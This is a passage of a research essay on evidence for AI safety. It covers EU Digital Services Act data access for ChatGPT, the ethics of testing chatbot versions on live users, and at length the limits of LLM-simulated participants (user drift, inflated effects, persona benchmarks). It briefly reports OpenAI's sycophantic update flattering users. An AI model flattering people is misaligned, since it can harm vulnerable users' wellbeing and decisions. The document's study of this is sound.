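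The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that it was the first AI chatbot to be designated and that its search function averages 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The extra duties apply from January 2027, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. Article 40 will not cover other developers' chatbots until the Commission designates them.

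It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Most of the safety questions concern conversations that don't involve web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not its messaging. But they argue that ChatGPT's chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess along with those of search. If regulators reject that argument, researchers may get data on how ChatGPT cites news sites but very little on how it affects lonely people.

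Article 40 provides two kinds of access. The easier one covers data already public on a service's interface. Marsh and Seiling (2026), in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*, explain that a €120 million fine on the social network X was based partly on this provision. This kind of access is of little use for studying a chatbot, because almost all conversations are private.

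Only vetted researchers can get access to private data. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) lists A/B test results among the data they can request, and says that commercial considerations should not automatically justify a refusal. A national regulator (Ireland's, for ChatGPT) has 80 working days to decide whether to pass a request on to the company, and can take longer in justified cases. A researcher who applied at the start of January 2027 might wait until late April or May just for that decision.

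The procedure has been in force only since October 2025. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), written by researchers who helped develop it, reports that significant barriers remain in practice. More fundamentally, Article 40 covers only data a company already holds. If an A/B test recorded only ratings and return visits, researchers cannot use a request to learn how the test affected loneliness.

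### The dispute over testing for harm on live users

Developers could record safety outcomes by adding a few questions to an ordinary A/B test. With a million people per arm, a 1% response rate to a question about loneliness would give 10,000 answers per arm, enough to detect an effect of 0.04 standard deviations. That is about as precise as the French trial of personal AI conversations, and it would require no recruitment. Slow effects would still take time to appear, but a test could start on the day a new version was ready. Developers could also use A/B tests to study overreliance, by randomly varying how a model displays its uncertainty and logging whether people catch errors that software has already identified.

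One problem with the survey is nonresponse bias. If people who enjoy being flattered are more willing to answer, the two groups of respondents will differ even if the chatbots have the same effects. Following up with a random sample of those who don't reply would help.

Supporters of live tests can also point out that developers change their products all the time without asking anyone. OpenAI gave the sycophantic update to everyone. If it had first tested the update for a month on a few thousand people and asked about their wellbeing and decisions, fewer people would have used it and we would now know more about its effects. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to a randomised comparison of two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. That objection is hard to defend if nobody knows which policy is better.

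The argument is much weaker when the developer has reason to think one version is harmful. By OpenAI's estimate, a million randomly chosen users would include about 700 with possible signs of psychosis or mania. They would not know they had been given a more flattering chatbot, and some might be too unwell to connect it with what was happening to them. Phang and colleagues, a group led mostly by OpenAI researchers, say that users should be told about experiments on emotional wellbeing and included only if they opt in.

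Requiring consent only for tests that measure wellbeing has a perverse result. A developer could try out a warmer personality and count return visits without anyone's permission, but would need permission to check whether the same personality makes people lonelier. The risk to users comes from the personality, and checking for harm makes it easier to stop the test in time. It seems better to require consent whenever a developer suspects that a version is harmful, whatever it plans to measure, and otherwise to let it monitor wellbeing without consent, provided it protects people's privacy.

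### Middle courses

**Opt-in panels.** A developer could invite users to join a panel whose members agree to receive different versions and answer regular questions. If one ChatGPT user in a thousand joined, the panel would have 1.2 million members. If a tenth of them answered, a study with two arms would have 60,000 people in each, enough to detect an effect of 0.016 standard deviations. When asking for consent, the developer could describe the kinds of change people might see without revealing which version they would get, then explain the rest afterwards.

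A panel estimates the effect on people who volunteer, and they differ from other users. Those most at risk may not join, and some of those who do should probably not receive a version that anyone suspects is harmful. People may also drop out, as they did in the trial by OpenAI and MIT, which recruited 2,539 people and ended with 981. OpenAI has said that it may add an opt-in "alpha" phase before some launches. As described, this phase would collect feedback from interested users. To be a panel of this kind, it would also need to assign versions at random and measure how people were doing.

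Developers can also run tests that only add protections, keeping the current product as the control and randomly giving some users an extra safeguard, such as a reminder to take a break. Nobody gets a version that the developer expects to be worse than the one they already have. The test can still provide evidence of harm. For example, if people become less lonely when the model flatters them less, the usual amount of flattery was making them lonelier.

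Safeguards can backfire, for example if a reply that recommends a helpline also ends the only conversation someone was willing to have, so the developer has to watch for harm both in the group that gets the safeguard and in the group that doesn't. It may also seem wrong to withhold a safeguard that probably works. A staged release reduces this problem by giving the safeguard to everyone in random order, with those still waiting as the control group. But the control group soon disappears, so the developer can't study slow effects.

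Developers could let independent researchers analyse their data in a secure processing environment, without taking it away. The EU's rules allow regulators to require this for sensitive data. The researchers could check the sample behind a published figure, read a few hundred flagged conversations where users had agreed to it, and see the results of tests the company had not published. This would address the main weakness of developers' own reports, which is that nobody can verify them. It would not make an unethical experiment acceptable, and the researchers would still have only the outcomes the developer chose to record.

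## Why a simulated person may not answer a question about people

Consent limits what developers can test on live users, and product logs leave out most of the outcomes that matter for safety. Simulated participants avoid both problems. Nobody gets hurt when a simulated user talks to a flattering chatbot for a month, and researchers can ask the simulated user about loneliness, beliefs or anything else. The objection is that the answers come from a language model, so they may not show how people would respond.

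### The argument and its two strengths

The objection has four premises:

1. A question about human response concerns what real people believe, decide, do or feel.
2. A simulation returns a language model's prediction of that response.
3. Researchers have good reason to trust such a prediction only if they have compared predictions with human data in similar cases.
4. The cases that matter most for safety are new models, new tactics, long exposure and vulnerable users, and they lack such data.

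So researchers have little reason to trust a simulation in the cases that matter most. Some critics go further and claim that a simulation can never be evidence about people. A weaker claim is that it can't be the final evidence, so someone has to study people before anyone bases a safety decision on the result.

The strong claim is false. A result is evidence for a hypothesis if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose simulations had shown harm for 80% of the chatbots that harmed real people and for 40% of those that didn't. A developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that a new chatbot is harmful runs a simulation, and it shows harm. The chance is now

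(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 18%

The simulation nearly doubled the developer's estimate, so it is evidence, though far from proof. The strong claim would be true only if the 80% and the 40% were equal for every simulator and every question. Hullman and colleagues cite large comparisons in which simulated effects correlate with the effects found in people, so the two percentages are not always equal.

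The weak claim is much harder to dismiss. The 80% and the 40% can only come from studies of people, and both figures could differ for a new kind of chatbot.

Other sciences rely on simulations, but they check them against the world. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and have done so for decades. Car makers simulate crashes on a computer and still crash real cars. Physical simulations also rest on laws that hold in new conditions, so an engineer can say something about a bridge nobody has built. Nobody has a comparably well-tested law of how people respond to a chatbot. These examples show that simulations can answer questions about the world, but they also support checking simulated people against real ones before trusting what the simulated ones say.

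The force of the weak claim depends on how much human data exists. Tens of thousands of people have taken part in experiments on short political conversations with AI, so researchers can check a simulation of another such conversation against a lot of evidence. They have almost no evidence for checking a simulation of a year with a companion chatbot.

### What simulated participants lack

**Uplift.** An uplift trial needs novices, and a language model has already learned most of what novices don't know. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared Norwegian fifth-graders with five models told to answer a reading test as a fifth-grader would. The pupils got 68.7% of the questions right, and the models got between 95.6% and 97.4%. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports more generally that models struggle to "unknow" things when a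 prompt tells them to.

A simulation that underestimates how much AI helps novices is dangerous because it makes AI look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues found that AI raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology tasks by about 12 percentage points. If simulated novices scored 60% without AI and 62% with it, the simulation would show an uplift of only 2 points.

*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) describes a test for such leaks. The prompt says that the simulated person has never heard of a particular item, and researchers check whether the model's ratings draw on knowledge of it anyway. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* suggests using a second model to estimate the probability that a person with a given background would know a fact, and letting the simulated person use the fact only that often. If 5% of novices know something, the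 second model would block it 95% of the time. But finding that 5% figure requires data from novices.

A simulated novice also can't do physical laboratory work. It can write that it transferred the sample, but it can't contaminate a cell culture or misjudge what healthy cells look like. At best, it could help researchers study the conversation between a novice and the AI, which is only part of what determines whether laboratory work succeeds.

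**Overreliance.** Researchers often have to decide in advance how much a simulated user trusts the AI. *Interactive Visual Gym* (2026) tests AI assistants on simulated cooks, including a novice with low skill and high trust and an expert with high skill and low trust. When making a burrito, the novice keeps asking for the next step, while the expert starts alone and corrects instructions that arrive too late. This is a sensible way to test whether an assistant can cope with both kinds of user, but it can't show how often real novices follow bad advice, because the researchers wrote the trust into the prompt.

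**Psychological harm.** Researchers can prompt a model to write as a lonely person would, but the simulated user is not lonely. No time passes for it between sessions, and it has no friends to see less often. If the model produces a report of feeling lonelier after 20 sessions, that report is a guess about how such a story would continue.

Developers of mental health tests for chatbots acknowledge that simulated users may not represent real patients. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) combines five psychiatric vulnerabilities with six conversational aims to create 30 simulated users, which it uses to test nine chatbots. The paper describes these users as a stress test for chatbots and warns that they are not calibrated copies of real patients. *SimAI* (2026), which uses simulated patients, also cautions that safety findings depend on the simulator's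 validity.

Simulated users don't always follow their instructions. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), researchers prompted simulated users to portray different levels of suicide risk and openness about it. Clinicians who read the conversations usually agreed with the intended level of risk. Their ratings of openness matched the instructions exactly less than half the time, although most were off by just one category. If a simulated user who is supposed to hide suicidal thoughts mentions them anyway, the chatbot faces an easier test than the researchers intended.

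It isn't obvious how a realistic user would behave. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the same safety test, points out that clinicians may judge realism by what they know from talk therapy, but people are usually much more direct with chatbots.

Some researchers see simulation as a way to study suicide without exposing vulnerable people to risk. In Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Human Research Participants?*, Matt Hodgkinson of the Committee on Publication Ethics argues that these people's vulnerability makes simulation more dangerous, because wrong answers could shape treatments and policies. Both points are right. A simulated user, like a scripted message, can show whether a chatbot gives a dangerous reply, but it can't show how that reply affects someone who is suicidal.

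**Persuasion.** A simulated reader's belief is text that a model outputs. The simulated reader has no money to donate and no memory that fades over the following month, so researchers can only ask it to predict a donation or how long an effect would last.

Predictions of stated beliefs are easier to check. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 391 people in the UK read Reddit comments on three topics and report their views before and after. Six models then simulated each person from their demographics and personality traits. When the models were also given the person's starting view, five of the six had no systematic bias in either direction. But with all the models, the simulated people chose neutral positions too often, and they changed their views more often than the real people did but by smaller amounts.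 The models also failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. This last failure is serious for safety researchers, who often need to know which of several tactics persuades people most.

### User drift

Simulated participants can give a wrong answer even if each one is a believable person. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, a Google DeepMind study, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) describe a problem they call user drift, in which a simulated participant becomes a different kind of person depending on the condition it is shown.

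Their example compares two AI health coaches. The prompt describes the simulated user only as a 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise and physical condition in technical terms, and the other keeps to generalities. To keep the conversation coherent, the model simulating the user may reply as a serious athlete to the technical coach and as a less active man to the other. If the simulated user reports being happier with the second coach, that coach may be better, or the model may have switched to simulating a man who is easier to please.

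Let L be what the prompt specifies about a person, X all of the person's characteristics, A the condition and Y the outcome. A trial and a simulation then estimate different averages for condition a:

trial: Σ E[Y | A = a, X] × P(X | L)

simulation: Σ E[Y | A = a, X] × P(X | A = a, L)

The sum runs over every kind of person X. In a trial, random assignment gives both coaches the same mix of people, P(X | L). In a simulation, the mix is P(X | A = a, L), which can change with the coach.

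Suppose 30% of 30-year-old men are serious athletes and two coaches are equally good. Athletes rate either coach 5 out of 10, and everyone else rates either coach 7. The shares of athletes in the simulation are invented.

| | Trial, either coach | Simulation, technical coach | Simulation, general coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious athletes | 30% | 80% | 10% |
| Average rating | 6.4 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

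The simulation shows a difference of 1.4 points where the true effect is zero, and simulating more users would not remove it.

This happens because language models learn mostly from text about people who chose their own circumstances. People who talk about exercise in technical terms tend to be athletes, so a model can reasonably infer from such talk that the speaker is an athlete. Lin and colleagues conclude that a simulated experiment resembles an observational study, even when it is designed like a randomised trial. Its results, like the link between heavy chatbot use and loneliness, may not show cause and effect. If lonely people are more likely to have affectionate conversations with a chatbot, a model may infer that the user is lonelier whenever the chatbot is warm. Warmth would then appear to cause loneliness.

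The simulated situation, like the simulated person, can differ from what the researcher intended. *LLM Personas as a Substitute for Field Experiments in Method Benchmarking* (2025) warns that changing a prompt to represent a treatment can alter other features of the scenario. For example, if the prompt raises a product's price, the model may also infer that the product is better.

### Checking for drift and repairing it

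Researchers can detect drift by asking about something that the condition couldn't have changed. A health coach can't affect whether a man competed in sport at school. If the simulated users who met the technical coach say yes far more often than those who met the other one, they are different people. Epidemiologists call such a question a negative control. Lin and colleagues measure the gap with the total variation distance,

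TVD = ½ Σ |P(Z | A = 1, L) − P(Z | A = 0, L)|

where Z is the answer to the control question and the sum runs over the possible answers. It is 0 if the answers have the same distribution in both conditions and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If every athlete in the example had competed at school and nobody else had, it would be ½(0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. Chance alone produces some distance. With 30 answers in each condition to a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, the average would be about 0.1 even without drift.

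Lin and colleagues tested six models in three settings, mostly with 100 simulated people and 30 trials each. In the survey setting, the simulated person read a statement for or against making border security a priority, then said how much of a priority reducing illegal immigration should be. In the other two settings, an AI assistant praised or criticized a book or a film, and the simulated person said how likely they were to read or watch it. The control questions covered race, citizenship and politics. The survey also asked about priorities such as climate change, and the other settings asked whether the person had already heard of the book or film.

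Drift was substantial in all three settings, although two of the smaller models showed very little in the film setting. Race is a better control question than views on other policies, because a statement about the border can't change anyone's race but might slightly change a real person's views on other policies.

The researchers proposed giving the simulated people fuller personas. After each round, they asked the simulated people about two further characteristics. For each person, they randomly picked one set of answers from either condition, added it to the description used in both, and started again. In the health-coach example, both coaches would then meet an athlete, or both would meet a non-athlete.

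| Details added to the persona | What happened to the drift |
|---|---|
| Region, income, education, marital status | Rose at first for several models in the survey |
| Religion and religious attendance | Fell for many models in all three settings |
| Answers to 20 questions chosen for the topic | Fell further, then levelled off |

The drift fell overall in the survey and for many models in the book and film settings, but GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, barely improved. Adding generic demographics could make the problem worse, which is worrying because researchers usually describe simulated people this way.

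The estimated effects changed over the first few rounds and then settled, which suggests that drift had been distorting them. But Lin and colleagues didn't run the same experiments on people, so they can't show that the estimates settled on the right values. A low distance can also be misleading, since some models in the book setting showed little difference on the demographic questions while their estimated effects were still changing.

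They suspect that better models drift more because they are better at working out who would be having a given conversation. If so, better models may not solve the problem. But the evidence is mixed, because the smallest model, Gemma-3-4B, hardly drifted in the film setting but drifted the most in the survey.

The statements about the border had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Flash's answers, before or after the repair. The researchers think this is probably because Google trains the model to stay neutral on sensitive topics, although they tested it with only ten simulated people. A model trained not to take sides can't show whether a chatbot would persuade a real voter.

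### Why agreement with past studies is not enough

Hullman and colleagues explain why a simulator that reproduces the results of old experiments may still be biased in the next study.

The model's training data may include the results of old experiments, so it can reproduce a famous result without being able to predict anything new. In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 comparisons of simulated and real participants, and only three tested predictions on data that the model could not have seen. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't check for overlap, but they can study events after the training data ends. If a chatbot came out after that date, though, the training data won't include how people responded to it either.

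Researchers can avoid this problem by listing every scenario they care about and testing a random sample of them on people. If there are 200 combinations of topic and message, results for 40 chosen at random show how accurate the simulator is across all 200, but not how accurate it is for a tactic that isn't on the list.

Even a simulator that is accurate on average can get a treatment effect badly wrong. If ε is the simulated answer minus the real one, the error in the estimated effect is

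E[ε | treatment] − E[ε | control]

Suppose average support for a policy is 52 points among people who talked to a chatbot and 50 among those who didn't. A simulator that predicts 53 and 49 is off by only one point for each group, and its errors cancel when averaged over everyone. But it estimates the chatbot's effect at 4 points when the true effect is 2.

Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model predicted the right human label 90% of the time. But using those predictions in a regression produced a bias of roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A developer who knew only that the simulator was 90% accurate would have been far too confident in the regression's results.

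Researchers can rule this out only if they know that the simulator's errors are unrelated to the condition under study. They can check by collecting human answers in both conditions, as in statistical calibration, but that requires at least a small trial with people.

### The case for simulation

Anthis and colleagues think these difficulties can be overcome. They begin by noting that human data is limited because representative samples are hard to recruit, studies cost more than many researchers can afford, and some people don't respond. Researchers could also use simulations to explore things that nobody can test on people, such as a large change in government policy.

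They name five challenges:

| Challenge | The problem | A proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | Simulated people are too alike | Base each one on a long interview with a real person |
| Bias | The model misrepresents particular groups | Supply richer background than a demographic label |
| Sycophancy | Answers are too agreeable | Ask the model to predict as an expert, not to play a person |
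| Alienness | The model matches people's answers but reaches them differently | Study the model's internal workings |
| Generalisation | The model fails in unfamiliar cases | Test repeatedly on new data as models improve |

Most studies have used only a few of the available methods, so Anthis and colleagues see a lot of room for improvement. They think researchers can already use simulations cautiously for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false alarms. They want researchers to register a simulation's predictions and human experts' forecasts before collecting human data. After simulations have made enough successful predictions in one area, such as survey experiments, researchers could rely on them more there.

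They argue, against critics who consider language models fundamentally unlike people, that theory can settle only so much and that the promise of simulation has to be tested empirically. This is a good answer to the strong claim, but in giving it they also concede the third premise of the argument against simulation, since the tests they have in mind compare simulations with people.

They also accept that the remedies for diversity, bias and sycophancy may not fully solve alienness or generalisation. Of these problems, generalisation matters most for safety, because a simulator has not been tested on cases such as a new model or an unfamiliar tactic.

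### The objections in "Six Fallacies"

The psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, sets out six mistakes behind the idea of replacing participants. The published version is *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*. The mistakes are:

- treating the prediction of text as human intelligence
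- assuming that a model answers like the average person
- taking agreement with human data as an explanation of human thought
- attributing a mind to the model
- reducing people to a label such as "Black woman"
- substituting model data for human evidence

Some of these reasons matter more for safety research than others. Zhicheng Lin argues that models have no experience of the world and no beliefs to report. That is a reason not to treat a simulated answer as testimony, but the answer could still be a good prediction. A developer who only wants to know how many people will follow wrong advice can use a simulator that doesn't think as people do, provided its predictions are reliable.

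A more damaging objection is that simulations assume an average person. Developers train models to be accurate, helpful and pleasant, while safety research is often about people who are mistaken, distressed or easily misled. Training on human feedback tends to produce agreeable personalities with low neuroticism, which makes a model a poor stand-in for someone in crisis. Models also understate the differences within groups, so a simulation could miss severe harm if it affects only a few unusual people.

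One objection to substituting simulated people for real ones is that researchers have to corroborate simulated data with human data before generalising from it to people, which undermines the reason for simulating them. Zhicheng Lin adds that simulated and human data may stop agreeing even if they agreed in the past, because attitudes to new technology can change quickly while a model's training data stays the same.

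This dilemma is less severe if one human study can validate many simulations. A developer might test 20 versions of a familiar chatbot on people and then use a simulator for the next 200 small updates. This advantage disappears if every important case is new enough to need its own human study.

*Six Fallacies* accepts simulation for role-play, quick tests of hypotheses and computational modelling, provided researchers validate the results against human data. Anthis and colleagues recommend something similar for now, but are much more hopeful about replacing human participants later. In *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, Flórez Sánchez (2025) argues that researchers who trust simulations should test whether they reproduce more complex patterns of behaviour, and that those who distrust them should compare the inner workings of models with those of the human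 mind. For safety, testing behaviour is more urgent, above all in long conversations and with vulnerable users, where a simulator's errors would do the most damage.

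## How closely simulated participants match real ones

A simulation can match people in at least five ways: the direction of an effect, its size, how widely people's answers spread, what a particular person would answer, and how people behave in a conversation. Success at one doesn't imply success at another. For example, if a chatbot changes the answer of one person in ten, a simulator that repeats everyone's earlier answer is right for 90% of people but predicts that the chatbot has no effect.

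### The direction and size of effects

In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with three language models in place of people. For each study, they generated as many simulated responses as there were human participants. They counted an effect as reproduced if it was statistically significant and had the same direction as in people. *Nature Computational Science* later published the work, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*.

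In the table, a main effect is the difference one factor makes on its own, and an interaction means that one factor changes the effect of another.

| Model | Main effects reproduced | Interactions reproduced | Significant main effects where people showed none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.7% | 45.7% | 67.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.6% | 61.7% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 76.2% | 62.9% | 82.8% |

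All three models are several generations old, so these rates don't measure what current models can do. They also describe an easy case, because Cui and colleagues used only written scenarios and left out studies that observed behaviour, followed people over time or had them interact in groups. Many of the safety questions in earlier sections need studies of those kinds.

On a standard scale for comparing correlations, the simulated effects averaged about twice the size of the human ones for GPT-4, 2.4 times for DeepSeek and 3.2 times for Claude. Simulated answers differed more between conditions than people's answers did, and varied less within each condition. If a simulation doubles the difference between conditions and halves the standard deviation, the effect in standard deviations (d) is four times too large. A researcher who used that d to plan a human trial would recruit a sixteenth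 of the people needed, by the sample-size rule n ≈ 16/d².

Accuracy also depended on the topic. GPT-4 reproduced 41.5% of effects involving race and 76.8% of the others, perhaps because its developer had trained it to give socially acceptable answers. Claude showed no clear difference between the two groups. The researchers found no sign that the models did better on studies that might have been in their training data, such as older or freely available ones. But they separated older studies from newer ones at 2022, which is a weak test for models trained later, because their training data could include both.

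Hullman and colleagues describe a more favourable result from 2024, when Hewitt and colleagues compared simulated and human effects in 70 preregistered survey experiments. The correlation was about 0.85, compared with about 0.5 in the study by Cui and colleagues, though the simulated effects were again too large. Human estimates contain chance error, so even a perfect simulator's correlation with them would be below 1. Cui and colleagues note that their 0.5 is comparable to the correlation earlier researchers found when they repeated experiments with new people.

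A high correlation is compatible with inflated effects, since a simulator that doubled every effect would score a perfect 1. It also depends on how much the effects differ from one another. If V is the variance of the true effects and E is the variance of the simulator's errors on the same scale, then

r² = V / (V + E)

At r = 0.85, the error variance E is about 0.38 times V, the variance of the effects. If a researcher instead compares versions of a single message, and their effects are spread only half as widely, V falls to a quarter and the same errors reduce the correlation to 0.63. So a simulator that can tell strong interventions from weak ones may be much worse at choosing between similar tactics.

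This may be why the six models that Pohl and colleagues tested failed to rank Reddit comments by how convincing people found them. The rank correlations were all between −0.04 and 0.02. People also disagreed with each other about the comments, which limits how well any simulator could have done.

### When a positive result carries no information

Suppose researchers have 100 candidate effects, of which 20 are real. They use a simulation that flags 81% of real effects and 83% of absent ones, the highest rates that Cui and colleagues found. On average, it flags 16.2 real effects and 66.4 absent ones, so 19.6% of the flagged effects are real, about the same as the 20% expected from picking at random.

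In general, if π is the share of candidates that are real, s is the share of real effects flagged and f is the share of absent ones flagged, then

share of flagged effects that are real = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

When s and f are equal, this equals π. A negative result is no more useful. The simulation leaves 17.4 candidates unflagged, and 3.8 of them, or 22%, are real, so a developer could not be reassured by a simulation that showed no harm.

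The 81% comes from Claude and the 83% from DeepSeek, and each is the highest rate among the three models. If we instead use each model's own two rates, 21% of the effects flagged by GPT-4 would be real, compared with 20% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek, so the conclusion barely changes.

Another reason the 83% is an upper limit is that it counts every effect that was not significant in people as absent, even though small studies miss real effects. Cui and colleagues suggest that simulated answers, which vary less, may reveal some of these missed effects. That is possible, but the models also exaggerated effects that people did show, so many of the extra findings are probably false.

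The two rates also use different standards, because a reproduced effect had to point in the right direction, while a false alarm could point in either. For GPT-4, both rates can be calculated by counting significant results in either direction. Across all main effects, 73.4% were significant in people and 80.6% in the simulation. GPT-4 gave false alarms on 67.8% of the effects that were not significant in people, so it must have produced a significant result for about 85% of those that were. Using these rates, the share of flagged effects that are real rises from 21% to 24%.

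If false alarms were split evenly between directions, counting only flags in the direction the researchers predicted would halve GPT-4's false-alarm rate to 34%, and 35% of the remaining flagged effects would be real. But a model may be able to guess the hypothesis from the study materials. Most false alarms would then point in the predicted direction, and counting only those flags would help less.

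Part of the problem is judging results by statistical significance. A researcher can generate any number of simulated answers, and with enough of them even a trivial difference becomes significant. The estimated size of a difference is more informative, though it may be inaccurate.

### The spread of answers

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, tested whether models can predict how a group's answers divide. They combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, covering moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys, and had 45 models estimate the share of people who chose each option. If P is the human shares, Q the predicted ones and U an equal share for every option, the score is

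S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

TVD is the total variation distance, which is also used to detect user drift. In practice, Hu and colleagues divide by the average distance for the whole dataset, because the formula doesn't work when people split evenly between answers.

Suppose 70% of people answer yes to a question and 30% answer no. Predicting an even split scores 0, and predicting 58% yes scores 100 × (1 − 0.12/0.20) = 40. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, scored about the same, at 40.8. Ten models scored below zero, which means their predictions were less accurate than an even split.

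Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions on questions where most people agree, but worsened them on questions where people are more divided. Models also had particular trouble simulating religious and ideological groups.

### One person's answers

Some researchers build a simulation of each participant. Hullman and colleagues describe how Park and colleagues based simulations on long interviews with 1,000 people. The simulations matched those people's answers to a large social survey 85% as well as the people matched their own answers when they retook it two weeks later. Toubia and colleagues took a similar approach with 2,058 people and reached 88% on behavioural economics experiments. These projects date from 2024 and 2025, so they too used older models.

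Comparing the simulation's accuracy with people's own consistency is fair, because nobody can predict answers that people would change. If people repeat 80% of their answers and the simulation gets 68% right, it scores 68/80 = 85%. But lucky guesses count fully toward this score.

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated participants with real ones. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four versions of a Llama model, without knowing which was which, and ranked them. GPT-4o then played each participant, using the person's demographics and their own description of their values. In one condition it ranked the person's real conversations, and in the other it held its own conversations and ranked those.

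| | Share of trials in which the favourite matched |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% |
| GPT-4o, after its own conversations | 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, reading the person's conversations | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 68.8% |

Dividing GPT-4o's score by people's self-consistency would give 58% when it read the real conversations (40.1/68.8), but random choice would get 36% on the same measure. GPT-4o's score was about a third of the way from chance to people's self-consistency when it read their conversations, and about a sixth of the way when it held its own conversations.

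The average rankings matched far better, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99 between simulated and human preferences. However, high correlations are easier to get by chance with only four models, and GPT-4o reversed the top two when it judged the real conversations. After its own conversations, it ranked the first model in the list best 44.9% of the time and the last 7.2%, while people chose the first 24.1% of the time and the last 28.6%. The researchers had randomised the order, so this bias largely cancelled out in the averages, but it still made predictions for individuals less accurate.

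Pohl and colleagues found that newer models also matched averages better than individuals. When given people's starting views, GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average bias of the six models, 0.01 points on a five-point scale. But its predictions for individual people were off by 0.82 points on average, the second-largest error.

The models needed to be given people's starting views. When they had to guess these from demographics and personality traits, all six got both the starting and the final views wrong. When researchers supplied the starting views, removing the demographics and personality traits made no consistent difference. Simulating persuasion therefore seems to require surveying real people first. Even that may not be enough for a long debate, because each round starts from the views simulated in the previous one, so errors can build up.

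### Realistic answers and wrong effects

If simulations with more realistic answers also gave more accurate treatment effects, researchers could judge a simulation by checking its answers, without running an experiment. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this with data from an earlier experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages about climate change or none. Three models simulated each participant's beliefs, support for climate policies and environmental action, all on a scale of 0 to 100.

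| | Average error in a person's answer | Average error in a treatment effect |
|---|---|---|
| Three language models | 24.3 to 26.1 points | 8.7 to 9.4 points |
| Two simple regressions fitted to human data | 23.0 to 23.7 points | 4.3 to 4.4 points |

The models predicted answers almost as well as the regressions did, but their errors in predicting treatment effects were twice as large. An error of about 9 points is as large as the average effect of a persuasive chatbot in the *Science* study, although the errors here were smaller for beliefs than for actions. Across countries, the correlation between errors in predicting answers and errors in predicting treatment effects was only 0.10.

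Choosing a prompt for its realism could make the estimated effects less accurate. Li and Ji judged realism using only the control group, as a researcher without trial results would have to. For every model, the most realistic answers came from a prompt that included the answers of similar respondents. That prompt made the estimated effects less accurate in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the estimated effect on action rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. Another prompt, which had the model reason from a person's values to their behaviour, made the estimates more accurate in eight of the nine combinations, but it didn't consistently do well on the realism check.

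The models also tied behaviour too closely to attitudes. The correlation between climate beliefs and action was 0.11 in real people but 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated people, and 0.75 with the prompt about values. When Li and Ji reversed the argument in a message, simulated attitudes generally shifted to match, but simulated actions showed no consistent pattern. A simulation with this flaw would probably have missed the finding that the conversations that changed opinions most did not win the most petition signatures.

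The three models are small and old by current standards, and larger ones may make smaller errors. But two more experiments, in 12 and 27 countries, also showed no consistent link between realism and accuracy, so a researcher can't assume that improving one will improve the other.

### Behaviour in conversation

Developers often use simulated users to test AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of similarity to people, which covered style, reactions to errors, task success and ratings of the agent. Groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7.

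The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information at the start and rarely objected when the agent made a mistake. This made the tasks easier, so agents succeeded more often than they did with people. The simulated customers also rated the agents too highly. The people were following a script too, so real customers with their own money at stake may differ from the simulations even more than these people did.

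*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of simulator alone could change an agent's success rate. The same agent succeeded in 67.0% of retail tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did.

They then gave people 18 of these tasks, chosen so that the agent's average success with simulated customers was 50%. With participants in the US, it was 45.2%. The averages were close because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8% of people, and on tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded with only 39.0%. Some of the gap on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance, because the researchers measured each task's difficulty with only five simulated runs.

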